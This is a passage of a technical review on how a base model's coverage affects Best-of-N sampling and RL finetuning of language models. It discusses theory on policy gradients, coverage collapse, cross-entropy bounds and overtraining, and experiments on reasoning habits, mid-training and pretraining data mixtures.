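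2. The algorithm estimates the reward weights from all the scored pairs. It then draws new responses from the initial policy, using rejection sampling to favour those with a high predicted reward. Where the spanner gives no reliable information, it sets the predicted reward to zero, so that it doesn't chase estimates that may be wildly off. It scores the new responses, improves its estimate and repeats.

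Poor coverage raises the number of draws in both steps, but not the number of scored responses. The algorithm needs only the weak oracle. Its output is not a finetuned model in the usual sense, because it answers each new question by drawing about C_cov responses from the initial policy and filtering them. Poor coverage therefore increases the number of draws for every answer, whereas RL finetuning is appealing because a single attempt becomes enough.

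Foster and colleagues show that a cleverer training objective can't replace the filtering in general, assuming the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture in complexity theory which implies that certain logic problems take exponential time. Under this assumption, no algorithm that explores only with linear softmax policies can both use little scored data and run in polynomial time, even if its running time may grow polynomially with exp(1/β), the ceiling on the coverage coefficient. XPO is such an algorithm, so its bonus can't be optimised efficiently in every case.

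The proof encodes a logic puzzle as a training problem. Each response stands for a clause of the puzzle, and each setting of θ stands for an attempted solution. Unless θ satisfies a large share of the clauses, the policy puts almost all of its probability on one empty response that carries no information about the reward. The algorithm must therefore nearly solve the puzzle before it can get a useful sample. SpannerSampling avoids this problem because it draws from the initial policy and filters the samples, and the filtered distribution is not a linear softmax policy. The theorem allows a simple method like OnlineDPO to run fast, but not to run fast and also need little data.

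Coverage of whole responses gets worse with length. If the target policy is twice as likely as the initial policy to choose the right token at each of 100 steps, the ratio of their probabilities is 2 for each token but 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, for the whole response. As a proof of concept, Foster and colleagues describe a version of their algorithm that can restart from any partial response, so the computation it needs depends on the token-level ratio. It works only if the target policy has a linear softmax form at every token, and a linear reward does not guarantee this.

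### From Best-of-N to policy gradients

None of these theorems is about GRPO. The lower bound describes the hardest case, where there is a single good response and no clues to finding it, but real problems often give partial clues. The algorithms assume fixed features, whereas RL finetuning usually changes the whole network. The proof that good coverage is sufficient applies to Best-of-N, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the minimal conditions for RL are unclear. Two papers from 2026 address this gap by analysing policy gradients, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO.

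*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a model that writes a response token by token, again with fixed features, on problems that each have exactly one correct response. The paper measures the initial policy by its likelihood quantile. If the quantile at 5% is 0.001, the policy's chance of a correct response is 0.001 or less on about 5% of problems. Higher quantiles are better. Policy A's quantile is 0.5 at every level, while B's is zero at every level below 50%.

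To reach an average error of ε, their policy-gradient variant needs a number of scored responses proportional to 1/Q(ε) + 1/ε, where Q(ε) is the quantile at level ε. They prove that no algorithm can do much better. If the initial policy is no better than random guessing, the number rises to kᴸ, with k possible tokens and responses of length L. A checker that marks every token as the model writes it, instead of only the finished response, reduces the worst-case number to about k × L. For 32 possible tokens and responses of length 128, that is about 4,000 instead of a number with 193 digits.

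In a synthetic experiment, the pretrained model's chance of a correct response was below one in a trillion on 4 of 32 problem types. The model was then trained for 4,000 steps with 1,024 attempts per step, and only finished responses were scored. Success on those four types stayed at zero, as expected with about four million attempts, while types that started with a higher chance improved. Token-by-token scoring raised the average on the four types as well.

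The variant with the best rate draws more attempts from the initial policy whenever the current policy fails, which GRPO does not do. The paper reports similar but slower behaviour when all attempts come from the current policy.

Their worst case is also more pessimistic than practice. They prove that on some problems pretraining either already reaches error ε or leaves Q(ε) no better than random guessing, so RL with pass/fail rewards has almost no useful role. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's large gain on AIME suggests that real base models often have a low but usable chance of success on many problems. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compare Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 maths problems. The post-trained model has higher quantiles, but both models are at zero on the hardest problems. They took only 64 attempts per problem, though, and a policy that succeeds 4% of the time has about a 1 in 14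 chance of failing all 64, so the zeros don't prove that the models couldn't solve those problems.

### Coverage can collapse during training

Best-of-N always draws from the initial policy, but a policy-gradient method draws from a policy that changes at every step, so good initial coverage helps it only if that coverage lasts. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that it may not. They measure coverage by the average number of attempts needed to see an optimal response, which is 1 ÷ (probability of an optimal response) averaged over problems. This average is 2 for policy A and infinite for policy B.

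They analyse REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method that PPO and GRPO build on, and construct a case in which this number starts at 6 or less, so six or fewer attempts would find the best response on average. Yet REINFORCE needs a number of steps that grows exponentially in 1/√ε to come within ε of the best reward. Making ε four times smaller roughly squares the number of steps. This happens even with exact gradients, so sampling noise is not the cause.

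For example, suppose there are three responses: the best has reward 1 and probability 15%, a common one has reward 0.95 and probability 80%, and a bad one has reward 0 and probability 5%. The average reward is 0.91. REINFORCE changes each response's logit in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage over the average, which is 0.15 × 0.09 = 0.0135 for the best response and 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.032 for the common one. The common response's logit rises more than twice as fast, and after the probabilities are normalised, the best response is less likely than before, even though the average reward has gone up. Later updates make the best response more likely again, but their size is proportional to its probability, so the recovery can be very slow.

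The theorem's construction needs rewards with more than two levels. With one problem and a pass/fail reward, the average reward is the probability of a correct response, so raising one can't lower the other. The theorem doesn't cover training one shared network on many problems, where RL could still raise the average reward while making some problems less likely to be solved, moving a policy like A towards one like B.

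A KL penalty for drifting from the initial policy does not prevent the collapse unless it is so strong that it also keeps the policy from improving. Huang and colleagues propose measuring drift from the most recent policy instead, and resetting this reference at regular intervals. Each round between resets then makes a small, controlled improvement, and these add up. If an algorithm solved every round exactly, the policy after t rounds would be proportional to π₀ · exp(tηr), where π₀ is the initial policy, r is the reward, and a smaller η means a stronger penalty. The best response would become more likely in every round, and the shortfall would be at most ln(C) ÷ (ηt), where C is the initial coverage number.

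Real algorithms solve each round only approximately. If the errors are small enough, a weaker guarantee still holds. On most problems (at least 79% for 100 rounds), every intermediate policy produces an optimal response at least half as often as the initial policy did. For simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with resets and for the methods used in the Kimi models, Huang and colleagues prove that the total numbers of samples and gradient steps grow only polynomially with C and 1/ε. For the PPO-style method, a fourfold smaller ε requires at most about 64 times as many steps, instead of squaring the number.

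These results come closest so far to proving that initial coverage governs RL finetuning, but they differ from common practice. They assume fixed features and a reward that is linear in them, and they use raw rewards, whereas GRPO uses normalised advantages. They also require each round to be solved fairly accurately, while developers commonly take one to four gradient steps per round and many leave out the KL penalty.

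In the code experiment by Aphale and Liu, the five checkpoints started RL with about equal coverage, as measured by pass@64, but the most heavily trained one lost most of its chance of success during GRPO. The theory can't explain this drop, because it assumes exact gradients and small steps, which never lower the average reward on the training problems. The drop must come from something the theory leaves out, such as the noise in groups of eight attempts, the size of the steps or a difference between training and test problems.

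## How next-token prediction produces coverage, and how overtraining can reduce it

Best-of-N and RL depend on coverage, but pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss. Chen and colleagues explain why minimising this loss usually gives good coverage, and their experiments show that late in training a lower loss can come with worse coverage. In this setting, Cov_N uses the distribution that generated the training data in place of the target policy.

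### A bound from the loss, and why it fails for long responses

Training can't change how unpredictable the data is, so a lower cross-entropy loss means a lower KL divergence between the data and the model. For each response, take the ratio of its probability in the data to its probability under the model. The KL divergence is the average of ln(ratio) over the data, and Cov_N is the share of responses for which ln(ratio) is at least ln N. If the average is small, large values must be rare, which gives the bound

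Cov_N ≤ KL ÷ ln(N/e), for N ≥ e.

With a KL divergence of 1 and N = 100, for example, the model undercovers at most 28% of the data. If the data contains correct responses reasonably often, Best-of-N can then come within ε of the data's success rate with about

N ≈ exp(KL/ε)

attempts. But the KL divergence is for whole responses, so it adds up the model's errors over all tokens. Suppose a model is off by 0.01 per token and we want ε = 0.1. For a response of 100 tokens, the KL divergence is 1 and the formula gives about 22,000 attempts. For 1,000 tokens, the KL divergence is 10 and the formula gives about 10⁴³ attempts, which is useless as a prediction.

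A better proof can't fix this approach, because the bound is nearly exact for some pairs of data and model. Chen and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence itself can grow with length, even for a model with one adjustable parameter. For some data distributions, any training method that returns such a model has at least a one in four chance of a KL divergence of H/(4n) or more, where H is the length and n is the number of training examples.

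Coverage can be good even when the KL divergence is large. Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through layered graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. At the end of training, the KL divergence was proportional to the number of layers, while Cov_N did not depend on it. In 94% of the graphs there was only one valid path, and the models learned these quickly. In another 5%, half of the layers offered two usable nodes, and the path in the data followed a rule too hard for the models to learn from the examples they had. A model that guesses at each of these forks gives the path in the data a probability of 2^(−H/2), where H here is the number of layers. The log ratio on these graphs therefore grows with H, which raises the KL divergence, but their effect on Cov_N is limited because they make up only 5% of the data.

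### A rare event

Chen and colleagues show the cause with an even simpler example. Suppose an event happens with a small probability p*, and the model estimates p* with a single number, the event's frequency in the training data. If p* is 0.001 and there are 500 training examples, there is a 61% chance that the event appears in none of them. The model then gives it a probability of zero, so the ratio for the event is infinite, and so is the KL divergence. But the event has only a 0.1% chance of happening, so Cov_N is 0.001 however large N is.

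With 10,000 examples, the event appears about ten times, and its estimated frequency is usually at least half of p*, so the model covers it to within a factor of two. Either the event is too rare to appear in a dataset of a given size, and so too rare to matter much for Cov_N, or it appears often enough for the model to learn it. In both cases Cov_N is at most on the order of 1/n.

### The general theorem

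The main theorem extends this to any class of models that can represent the data distribution. It concerns the maximum-likelihood model, the one in the class with the lowest cross-entropy loss on the n training examples. In simplified form, with high probability and up to a constant factor,

Cov_N ≤ (1/ln N) × (fine complexity ÷ n) + (coarse complexity ÷ n).

Complexity here is the logarithm of the number of models needed so that every model in the class is close to one of them. Under the fine complexity, two models are close if they give nearly the same probability to every response, while the coarse complexity lets the probabilities differ by a factor as large as a small power of N. The first term is usually larger for rich model classes, and it shrinks as N grows. The second accounts for rare events that the data may not contain, as in the example above. Neither term depends explicitly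 on the length of the responses or on how large the ratios can get.

The proof relies on the fact that each training response a model fails to cover lowers its log-likelihood by at least ln N relative to the true data distribution. Suppose there are 10,000 training responses and N is 100, so ln N is about 4.6. A model that fails to cover 500 of them loses at least 2,300. The true distribution is one of the candidates, so the model with the highest likelihood must score at least as well, and it has to make up any such loss on the other responses by fitting chance patterns in the sample. Standard statistical arguments limit how much it can gain by doing so. If the limit is 460, the model can fail to cover at most 100 responses, or 1%. At N = 10,000 it loses at least twice as much per failure, so it can fail to cover at most 50.

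It remains to show that the share of uncovered responses in the sample is close to the share among new ones. This only requires counting uncovered responses, not estimating how small their probabilities are, so a coarse comparison of models is enough. The argument shows that models with poor coverage have poor likelihood, but it does not bound the KL divergence, which can be huge because of a few responses that never appeared in training.

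For models that choose each token using a limited number of fixed features, the resulting bound is nearly independent of length. When the number of features is unlimited, the bound instead depends roughly on the number of tokens at which there is a real choice. In a worked solution to a maths problem, many tokens follow almost automatically from the ones before, so this number can be much smaller than the solution's length.

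The theorem makes some strong assumptions. The data must contain good responses to the later task with reasonable probability, because matching the data doesn't help if it contains no solutions. The prompts in pretraining must be distributed like those in the later task, although Chen and colleagues say this assumption is easy to relax with some loss. The model class must also be able to represent the data distribution, though Chen and colleagues prove weaker guarantees for some cases in which it can't.

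### What gradient descent loses on long sequences

The theorem assumes that training finds the model with the lowest loss, but developers use gradient descent and usually go through the pretraining data about once. For models with fixed features, Chen and colleagues prove that plain stochastic gradient descent, with one update per sequence, brings back the dependence on sequence length. In their worst case, Cov_N after T updates is at least on the order of H/(T·ln N), so sequences ten times as long need about ten times as many updates.

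This happens because the gradient grows in proportion to the sequence length for some prompts and stays small for others. No single learning rate suits both, because training diverges on the first kind unless the learning rate is small, and with a small learning rate the model learns the second kind very slowly.

Normalising the gradient, or dividing it by its own size before each update, removes the dependence on length. It works only with batches of several sequences, since dividing single noisy gradients by their size would bias the updates. As the target for Cov_N gets smaller, the amount of data this method needs also grows faster than the amount the maximum-likelihood model needs. Adam, the optimiser that most developers use, also rescales its updates, though separately for each parameter. Chen and colleagues think it may have a similar benefit, but they haven't proved it.

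### When a lower loss means worse coverage

All of these guarantees concern models that can fit the data, but Chen and colleagues built a task that their model could not fit completely. They pretrained a small transformer on a mixture of path-finding problems, then finetuned it for 50,000 steps on two kinds of graph, each with four valid paths. The path in the data followed one rule in 90% of the graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%. The prompt contained enough information to tell which rule applied, but the model could not yet work it out.

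The KL divergence improved throughout finetuning, but Cov_N improved at first and then got worse during the second half. This can happen, for example, in a simplified case where the model has learned both rules but can't tell which one applies, so it follows the common rule with probability q and the rare rule otherwise.

| | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Pass@1 | 50% | 82% |
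| Pass@8 | 99.6% | 95.7% |
| Cov_8 | 0 | 10% |

The loss is lowest at q = 0.9, so training moves towards it. Pass@1 rises, but the model now finds the right path for the rare graphs only once in ten attempts instead of once in two. The average loss can fall when many common cases improve slightly, even if the right answers to rare cases become several times less likely. This isn't overfitting in the usual sense, because each batch contained new examples.

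Developers normally choose the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss, which would have been a poor choice in this experiment. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament instead. Each candidate checkpoint computes the probability of the same held-out responses. The developer then compares each checkpoint with every other one, measuring the share of responses to which the other assigns at least N times as much probability. A checkpoint's score is the largest of these shares, and the developer picks the checkpoint with the lowest score.

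In the example above, with N = 4, the balanced checkpoint gives the paths in the rare 10% of graphs five times as much probability as the later checkpoint does, so the later checkpoint scores 10%. On the common graphs, the later checkpoint gives only 1.8 times as much probability as the balanced one, so the balanced checkpoint scores zero and wins with the lower score. In the actual experiment, the tournament also picked checkpoints with a higher pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence.

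Unlike pass@k, the tournament needs no sampling and no checker. Its guarantee holds even if no candidate fits the data, but the guarantee is loose. With N = 10,000, one version of the guarantee compares the winner's coverage at a scale of a million with the best candidate's at a scale of 100, and adds an error of about 1%.

### A test on a 7B model

The graph models were tiny, so real language models may not lose coverage in the same way. The 2026 tests of this question used models with up to 7 billion parameters. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) finetuned the OLMo-3 7B base model on one mathematics dataset and three programming datasets, then tested the resulting models on several benchmarks, for a total of 18 dataset-benchmark pairs.

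They first looked at the problems that the base model solved in some of its attempts (pass@16 between 5% and 95%). They used the change in each problem's pass@1 to estimate how much ordinary SFT had raised pass@16 on some problems and lowered it on others. In 11 of the 18 combinations, the losses were larger than the gains.

Their remedy, TailSFT, reduces training on responses the model has already learned. Making a well-covered response more likely does not improve coverage, and it takes probability away from other responses. TailSFT records the loss on every training example before SFT begins. At each step, it drops the part of the batch whose loss has fallen the most since then and trains normally on the rest.

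In theory, a rule for stopping training can preserve coverage better if it compares the loss on each solution with its starting value. Suppose the base model gives one correct solution a probability of 4% and another 0.4%. A rule that stops training on a solution once it is ten times as likely as at the start stops at 40% and 4%, which keeps the base model's relative preference between them. A single fixed threshold pushes both towards the same probability. Malladi and colleagues prove that the relative rule can always match or beat the coverage of both ordinary SFT and a fixed threshold in an idealised setting, where the target policy is the base model restricted to correct responses. The proof assumes an optimal choice of stopping point.

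Malladi and colleagues then ran GRPO with groups of four answers on the ordinary SFT and TailSFT checkpoints. Each cell in the table gives two scores in percent, first with ordinary SFT and then with TailSFT.

| SFT data | Test | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@16 before RL | Pass@1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | AIME 2022–2025 | 3.7 / 4.0 | 15.2 / 18.3 | 14.4 / 15.6 |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | MATH-500, hardest level | 24.8 / 25.2 | 66.4 / 69.2 | 57.7 / 60.3 |
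| BigCode | MBPP+ (code) | 53.0 / 51.4 | 74.7 / 78.8 | 69.6 / 73.5 |
| Magicoder | MBPP+ (code) | 55.4 / 54.6 | 75.3 / 78.7 | 70.5 / 73.2 |
| OpenCodeInstruct | MBPP+ (code) | 58.3 / 55.8 | 81.2 / 82.4 | 74.7 / 76.3 |

TailSFT gave a better result after RL in all five comparisons, including the three on code, where it had started with a lower pass@1. Comparing the six MBPP+ checkpoints across datasets, pass@16 before RL ranks them in exactly the same order as pass@1 after RL, although two were practically tied. Pass@1 before RL has a rank correlation of only 0.54 with pass@1 after RL. Six checkpoints is a small sample, but the result agrees with what Kang and colleagues found for pass@64.

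TailSFT raised pass@16 in 15 of the 18 combinations and lowered it in the other three, by at most 2.7 points. The largest gain, from 24.2% to 41.0%, was on a test of predicting what a program will output. Better coverage probably doesn't explain all of that gain, because pass@1 also tripled on the test, and ordinary SFT seems to have damaged the skill in general.

### Longer pretraining can make a model harder to finetune

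SFT on a narrow dataset can reduce coverage, and pretraining for too long may also make a model perform worse after finetuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* by finetuning checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B. The base model kept improving on every test as pretraining went on. But after finetuning on a dataset of assistant conversations, the checkpoint with 3 trillion pretraining tokens did up to 3% worse than the one with 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of school science questions. It performed about as well as the checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

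When OLMo-1B was finetuned to work with images, its scores on the image task did not fall with longer pretraining, but it lost more of its other abilities. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the model with longer pretraining ended up worse than the one with less.

The checkpoints all came from one training run with a falling learning rate, so they differed in learning rate as well as in amount of pretraining. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise damaged predictions of ordinary web text more in models that had been pretrained on more tokens. Early in pretraining, the base model improves faster than the damage from noise grows, but later the damage grows faster, so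 the error of the noisy model first falls and then rises.

Finetuning with a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Choosing the best learning rate for each model helped only partly. Longer pretraining still made the finetuned models worse at web text on four of six finetuning datasets, and worse at the finetuning task itself on two. A smaller learning rate preserves more of what the model knows but also limits what it can learn during finetuning.

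Springer and colleagues explain this with a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its task one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the pretraining loss but makes the network more sensitive to noise. If the noise has variance γ² and the network has d inputs and outputs, the noisy model gets worse once the next feature has σ < 2dγ². With larger noise, this happens earlier in training.

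This mechanism differs from the one in the graph experiment of Chen and colleagues, where the model lost coverage while its loss was improving. Here, the base model gets better by every measure, and the damage appears only after something changes its weights. Springer and colleagues did not measure coverage, and they tested only supervised finetuning and noise, leaving RL to future work. The claim that overtraining harms RL finetuning is therefore an extrapolation from their results.

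The effect may not occur in larger models trained on the usual amounts of data. Springer and colleagues didn't find it in 7B models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas OLMo-1B got worse after about 2,500 per parameter. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. If the threshold depends on this ratio, which nobody has established, small models with very long pretraining are most at risk.

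Developers may also be able to avoid some of the damage from overtraining by changing how they finetune. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares ordinary finetuning with two alternatives, changing gradually from the pretraining loss to the finetuning loss and mixing some pretraining text into the finetuning data. Both reduced the damage and still performed well on the finetuning task. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) likewise looks for the cause in the optimisation process rather than in a limit on how much a model of a given size can store.

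RL may change less of what a model learned in pretraining than SFT does, in which case overtraining should do less harm before RL than before SFT. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1B model on 50 billion tokens and applied SFT or GRPO to checkpoints along the way. SFT on maths problems lowered the average score on six tests unrelated to maths by four to eight points, while GRPO left it almost unchanged.

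Bansal and colleagues couldn't test this directly, because they trained their model on only 50 tokens per parameter, far below the range where Springer and colleagues saw a decline. Among their checkpoints, those with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterward. Even the checkpoint trained on 4 billion tokens improved from about 2% to about 18% on GSM8K after RL, although some runs from the earliest checkpoints didn't improve. The largest model they pretrained had 4 billion parameters, and they call tests at the scale of leading models essential future work.

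The content of the extra training matters as well as its amount. In *EvoLM* (2025), which covers models of 1 and 4 billion parameters, continued pretraining on text from one domain gradually weakened general abilities, and mixing in a small amount of general text limited the decline. But without enough pretraining on a domain, SFT gave poor results in that domain, and RL could make them worse.

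## Reasoning habits and pretraining data that a language model brings to reinforcement learning

Two base models of the same size and with similar starting scores can respond very differently to RL. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) found a clear case of this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers using the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The puzzle depends more on search than on mathematical knowledge.

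Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with about 3 billion parameters, went through the same RL training, which consisted of 250 steps of PPO with four attempts per puzzle. Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and its accuracy began to climb. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

### Four habits of reasoning

Gandhi and colleagues compared how the models reason, focusing on four habits. Verification is checking an intermediate result, such as working out that 8 × 35 is 280 and noting that this is too high. Backtracking is dropping an approach that isn't working and trying another. Subgoal setting is choosing an intermediate result to aim for. Backward chaining is working back from the target, for example by looking for numbers that divide it.

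Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, counted these habits in the outputs. Before RL, Qwen showed all four more often than both the small Llama and Llama-3.1-70B, which is over twenty times larger than Qwen. The 70B model generally showed them more often than the small Llama but still rarely backtracked. During RL, Qwen's accuracy rose as it verified and backtracked more often, while the small Llama did little of either throughout.

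Backtracking would probably help because, combined with verification, it works something like Best-of-N within a single answer. If one combination of numbers works 5% of the time, a model that tries ten independent combinations in an answer, and recognises a correct one, succeeds about 40% of the time. The initial policy's coverage therefore depends partly on how often it produces answers that backtrack and verify.

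### Adding the habits to Llama

Qwen and Llama differ in far more than these habits, so the comparison alone can't show that the habits matter. Gandhi and colleagues therefore tried "priming", a small amount of SFT on Countdown solutions before RL. Claude-3.5-Sonnet wrote the solutions to show specified habits. One dataset showed all four habits, one showed only backtracking, and three showed backtracking and one other habit. There were also two control datasets. In one, the reasoning section was empty. In the other, it was filled with placeholder tokens to match the length of the solutions in the four-habit dataset.

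After priming with backtracking, Llama improved substantially under RL and matched or exceeded Qwen. The controls left it at 30–35%, about the same as without priming, so neither seeing Countdown puzzles nor writing longer answers explains the gain. Qwen got worse after priming with empty reasoning, because it stopped using the habits. Starting from a model primed with all four habits, RL strengthened backtracking and verification and reduced the other two, although those remained when the priming data paired them only with backtracking.

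In another version of the four-habit dataset, every solution was wrong. Llama trained on this version did as well after RL as it had with correct solutions. This agrees with Misra and colleagues' experiment, in which RL repaired the damage from corrupted worked solutions. But a wrong Countdown solution still has useful content. It contains valid arithmetic, uses the given numbers, and shows the routine of trying combinations and rejecting them.

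A further experiment used material unrelated to Countdown. Gandhi and colleagues had a 32B Qwen model search 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages, and found that backtracking and verification were rare even there. From one collection, OpenWebMath, they selected documents that showed the habits and a control group that showed hardly any. The 32B model rewrote both groups in the same question, thoughts and answer format, giving two datasets of 8.3 million tokens each. Llama performed about as well as Qwen under RL after continued pretraining on the habit-rich documents, but improved little after continued pretraining on the control documents.

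Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the habits causally affect how much a model gains from RL. The OpenWebMath result is the best evidence for this because it separates the habits from practice at the game. However, pages that show someone changing their approach may also cover harder problems or explain them more fully, so the result doesn't completely isolate the effect of the habits. The experiments also ran RL on only one game, which rewards search.

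### Behavior Injection: a lower score before RL, a higher one after

Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior Injection*, start from the question of how much one GRPO step on one question improves a model on other questions. Suppose a share α of the sampled answers is correct. For a small step, the improvement is roughly proportional to

√(α(1 − α)) × (average effect of the correct answers − average effect of the wrong ones),

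where the effect of an answer is how much the average reward on other questions would rise if that answer became more likely. The square root is zero when all answers are right or all are wrong, and highest, at 0.5, when half are right. At α = 20% or 80% it is still 0.4. This agrees with a rule of thumb in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, that RL is most useful where the base model succeeds on roughly 20–80% of attempts.

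The part in brackets depends on how much the model's answers to different questions have in common. A habit that recurs across questions could increase it, because strengthening the habit on one question would help on the others. Cen and colleagues therefore inserted habits into SFT examples automatically. They represented each word problem as a graph of quantities, some of which can be calculated only after others. Some of the altered solutions show exploration, by starting to calculate a quantity too early, pointing out that information is missing and going back. Others make better use of what the model already knows, by collecting the relevant facts before a step or splitting a calculation into smaller ones.

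The table shows accuracy in percent before and after RL for models trained on either the original or the altered SFT examples. iGSM and PromptBench are sets of artificial arithmetic and logic problems.

| Task | Model | Original examples | With injected habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptBench | Qwen-1.5B | 13.6 → 37.8 | 2.2 → 55.2 |
| PromptBench | Llama-1B | 12.6 → 27.8 | 6.0 → 47.6 |
| iGSM | Qwen-1.5B | 40.2 → 46.2 | 44.8 → 91.4 |
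| iGSM | Qwen-3B | 38.0 → 57.2 | 59.2 → 89.6 |
| iGSM | Llama-1B | 29.6 → 31.0 | 40.4 → 64.6 |

On PromptBench, the injected habits lowered the score before RL but raised it afterwards. On iGSM they raised both scores, so the method does not depend on a low starting score. The two versions of Qwen-1.5B started less than five points apart on iGSM, but one gained 6 points from RL and the other gained 47.

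Part of the reason is how the successes were spread across the questions. Cen and colleagues drew eight answers to each of 2,000 iGSM questions before RL. The models with injected habits had the largest share of questions with both right and wrong answers, and GRPO learns only from such questions. Another method, which added solutions with the steps in a different valid order, mainly increased the number of questions the model always got right. The estimated effect of each training step on other questions was also larger with injected habits.

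How often the examples showed the habits made little difference, as long as they sometimes did. Each habit helped Qwen by itself, while Llama-1B needed the combination for a large gain. The inserted text comes from each problem's own graph, so it shows which facts a step needs as well as a general way of reasoning. This is a weakness of the design, because some of the gain may come from better instruction in these particular problems.

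### Mid-training on mathematics

*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied the gap between Llama and Qwen on ordinary mathematics, with far more data. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B typically wrote a final answer at once and then repeated itself up to the 4,096-token limit. It gained little on most tests and got worse on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-3B's answers grew steadily longer, and its scores rose on all the tests.

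Wang and colleagues tried to close this gap with mid-training, a stage of next-token training on more specialised data between pretraining and RL. They trained one copy of Llama on 20 billion tokens from each of two collections of mathematical web pages, and the two models scored similarly before RL. RL then significantly improved the model trained on MegaMath-Web-Pro, the better-curated collection, but hardly improved the one trained on FineMath-4plus, which still produced endless repetition.

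Replacing a tenth of the web text with long worked solutions, which may include reflection and backtracking, also made little difference before RL but a large one afterward. But it made RL unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy. Wang and colleagues reduced this instability by changing the prompt and raising the length limit in stages from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. Short worked solutions brought no benefit after RL until the researchers added about 1% ordinary instruction-following conversations.

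Models with 70 and 100 billion tokens of mid-training had comparable scores on the usual measures before RL, but the one with 100 billion did better after it.

For the final OctoThinker models, Wang and colleagues trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text, then trained three versions on 20 billion more tokens, which included long worked solutions, short ones or both. Before RL, the 3B models averaged 23.5% (long), 25.5% (short) and 27.3% (both) on four mathematics tests, compared with 10.6% for the original Llama. After RL, the model trained on long solutions, which had scored lowest of the three, performed on par with Qwen2.5-3B, and the other two were slightly behind, especially on hard tests. At 1B parameters, though, the model trained on long solutions was slightly behind the others after RL.

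Much of the long-solution data came from DeepSeek's reasoning models, which had already been trained with RL. Mid-training on this data teaches Llama both the mathematics and the reasoning habits of those models, so it is impossible to tell from the result which of the two mattered.

Bansal and colleagues compared the effects of adding relevant pretraining data and using a larger model. They pretrained a 1B model on an additional 10 billion tokens, mainly mathematics and reasoning, and a 4B model on the original 50 billion. The 4B model scored higher on MATH, a set of competition problems, before and after RL, but gained no more from RL than the original 1B model. The 1B model with the extra data gained substantially more. Increasing the number of RL attempts per question did not change the final result.

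Mid-training may not close the gap completely. *Distributional Clarity* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used the same DAPO procedure to train Qwen2.5-7B and the version of OctoThinker-8B with both kinds of solution. On AIME 2024, OctoThinker scored 4.9% and Qwen scored 12.2%. Qwen also solved about 91% of the problems that OctoThinker solved at least once in 256 attempts, and it was usually more reliable on these shared problems.

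They attribute this to how well a model's probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. Qwen gave its correct and incorrect answers clearly different probabilities, while those of OctoThinker and Llama overlapped. A training method that puts more weight on questions with poor separation raised OctoThinker to 8.2% and Qwen to 18.1%, which widened the gap between them in percentage points. The analysis describes models that had already been through RL, so it can't show whether the separation was a property of the initial policies.

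### Controlling everything the model has seen

Nobody outside Meta and Alibaba knows exactly what data Llama and Qwen were pretrained on. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) avoided this problem by pretraining 100-million-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial problems.

Each problem begins as a graph. Its nodes are quantities, such as the number of lions in a zoo, and its arrows show which quantities are used to calculate others by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The number of operations sets the difficulty. A template turns the graph into a word problem about a zoo, a group of schools or a film festival, so the same calculation can appear in different settings. A program also writes a step-by-step solution in a workable order. To grade a trained model's answer, another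 program reconstructs the graph from the model's solution and marks the answer correct only if every step and the final result are right.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained models mostly on zoo problems of 2 to 20 operations, with school problems of only 2 operations making up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the data. They then applied GRPO to about 200,000 problems of 2 to 20 operations, half about zoos and half about schools. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed on them. At 1%, it succeeded even on school problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining data had included long calculations only in zoo problems.

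The figure of 1% depends on the setup, as further experiments show:

| School problems in pretraining | School problems in the RL data | Result on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.1%, 2 operations only | 50% | RL fails |
| 1% or 10%, 2 operations only | 50% | RL succeeds, up to 20 operations |
| 1%, 2 operations only | 0 or 1% | Little improvement |
| 1%, 2 operations only | 10% | Pass@128 rises by more than 76 points |
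| 0.1%, 2 to 20 operations | 0% | Substantial transfer |

Pretraining exposure of 0.1% was too little when it covered only the simplest problems, but enough when it covered the full range of difficulty. When pretraining included only the simplest problems, the RL data also needed a fair number of school problems.

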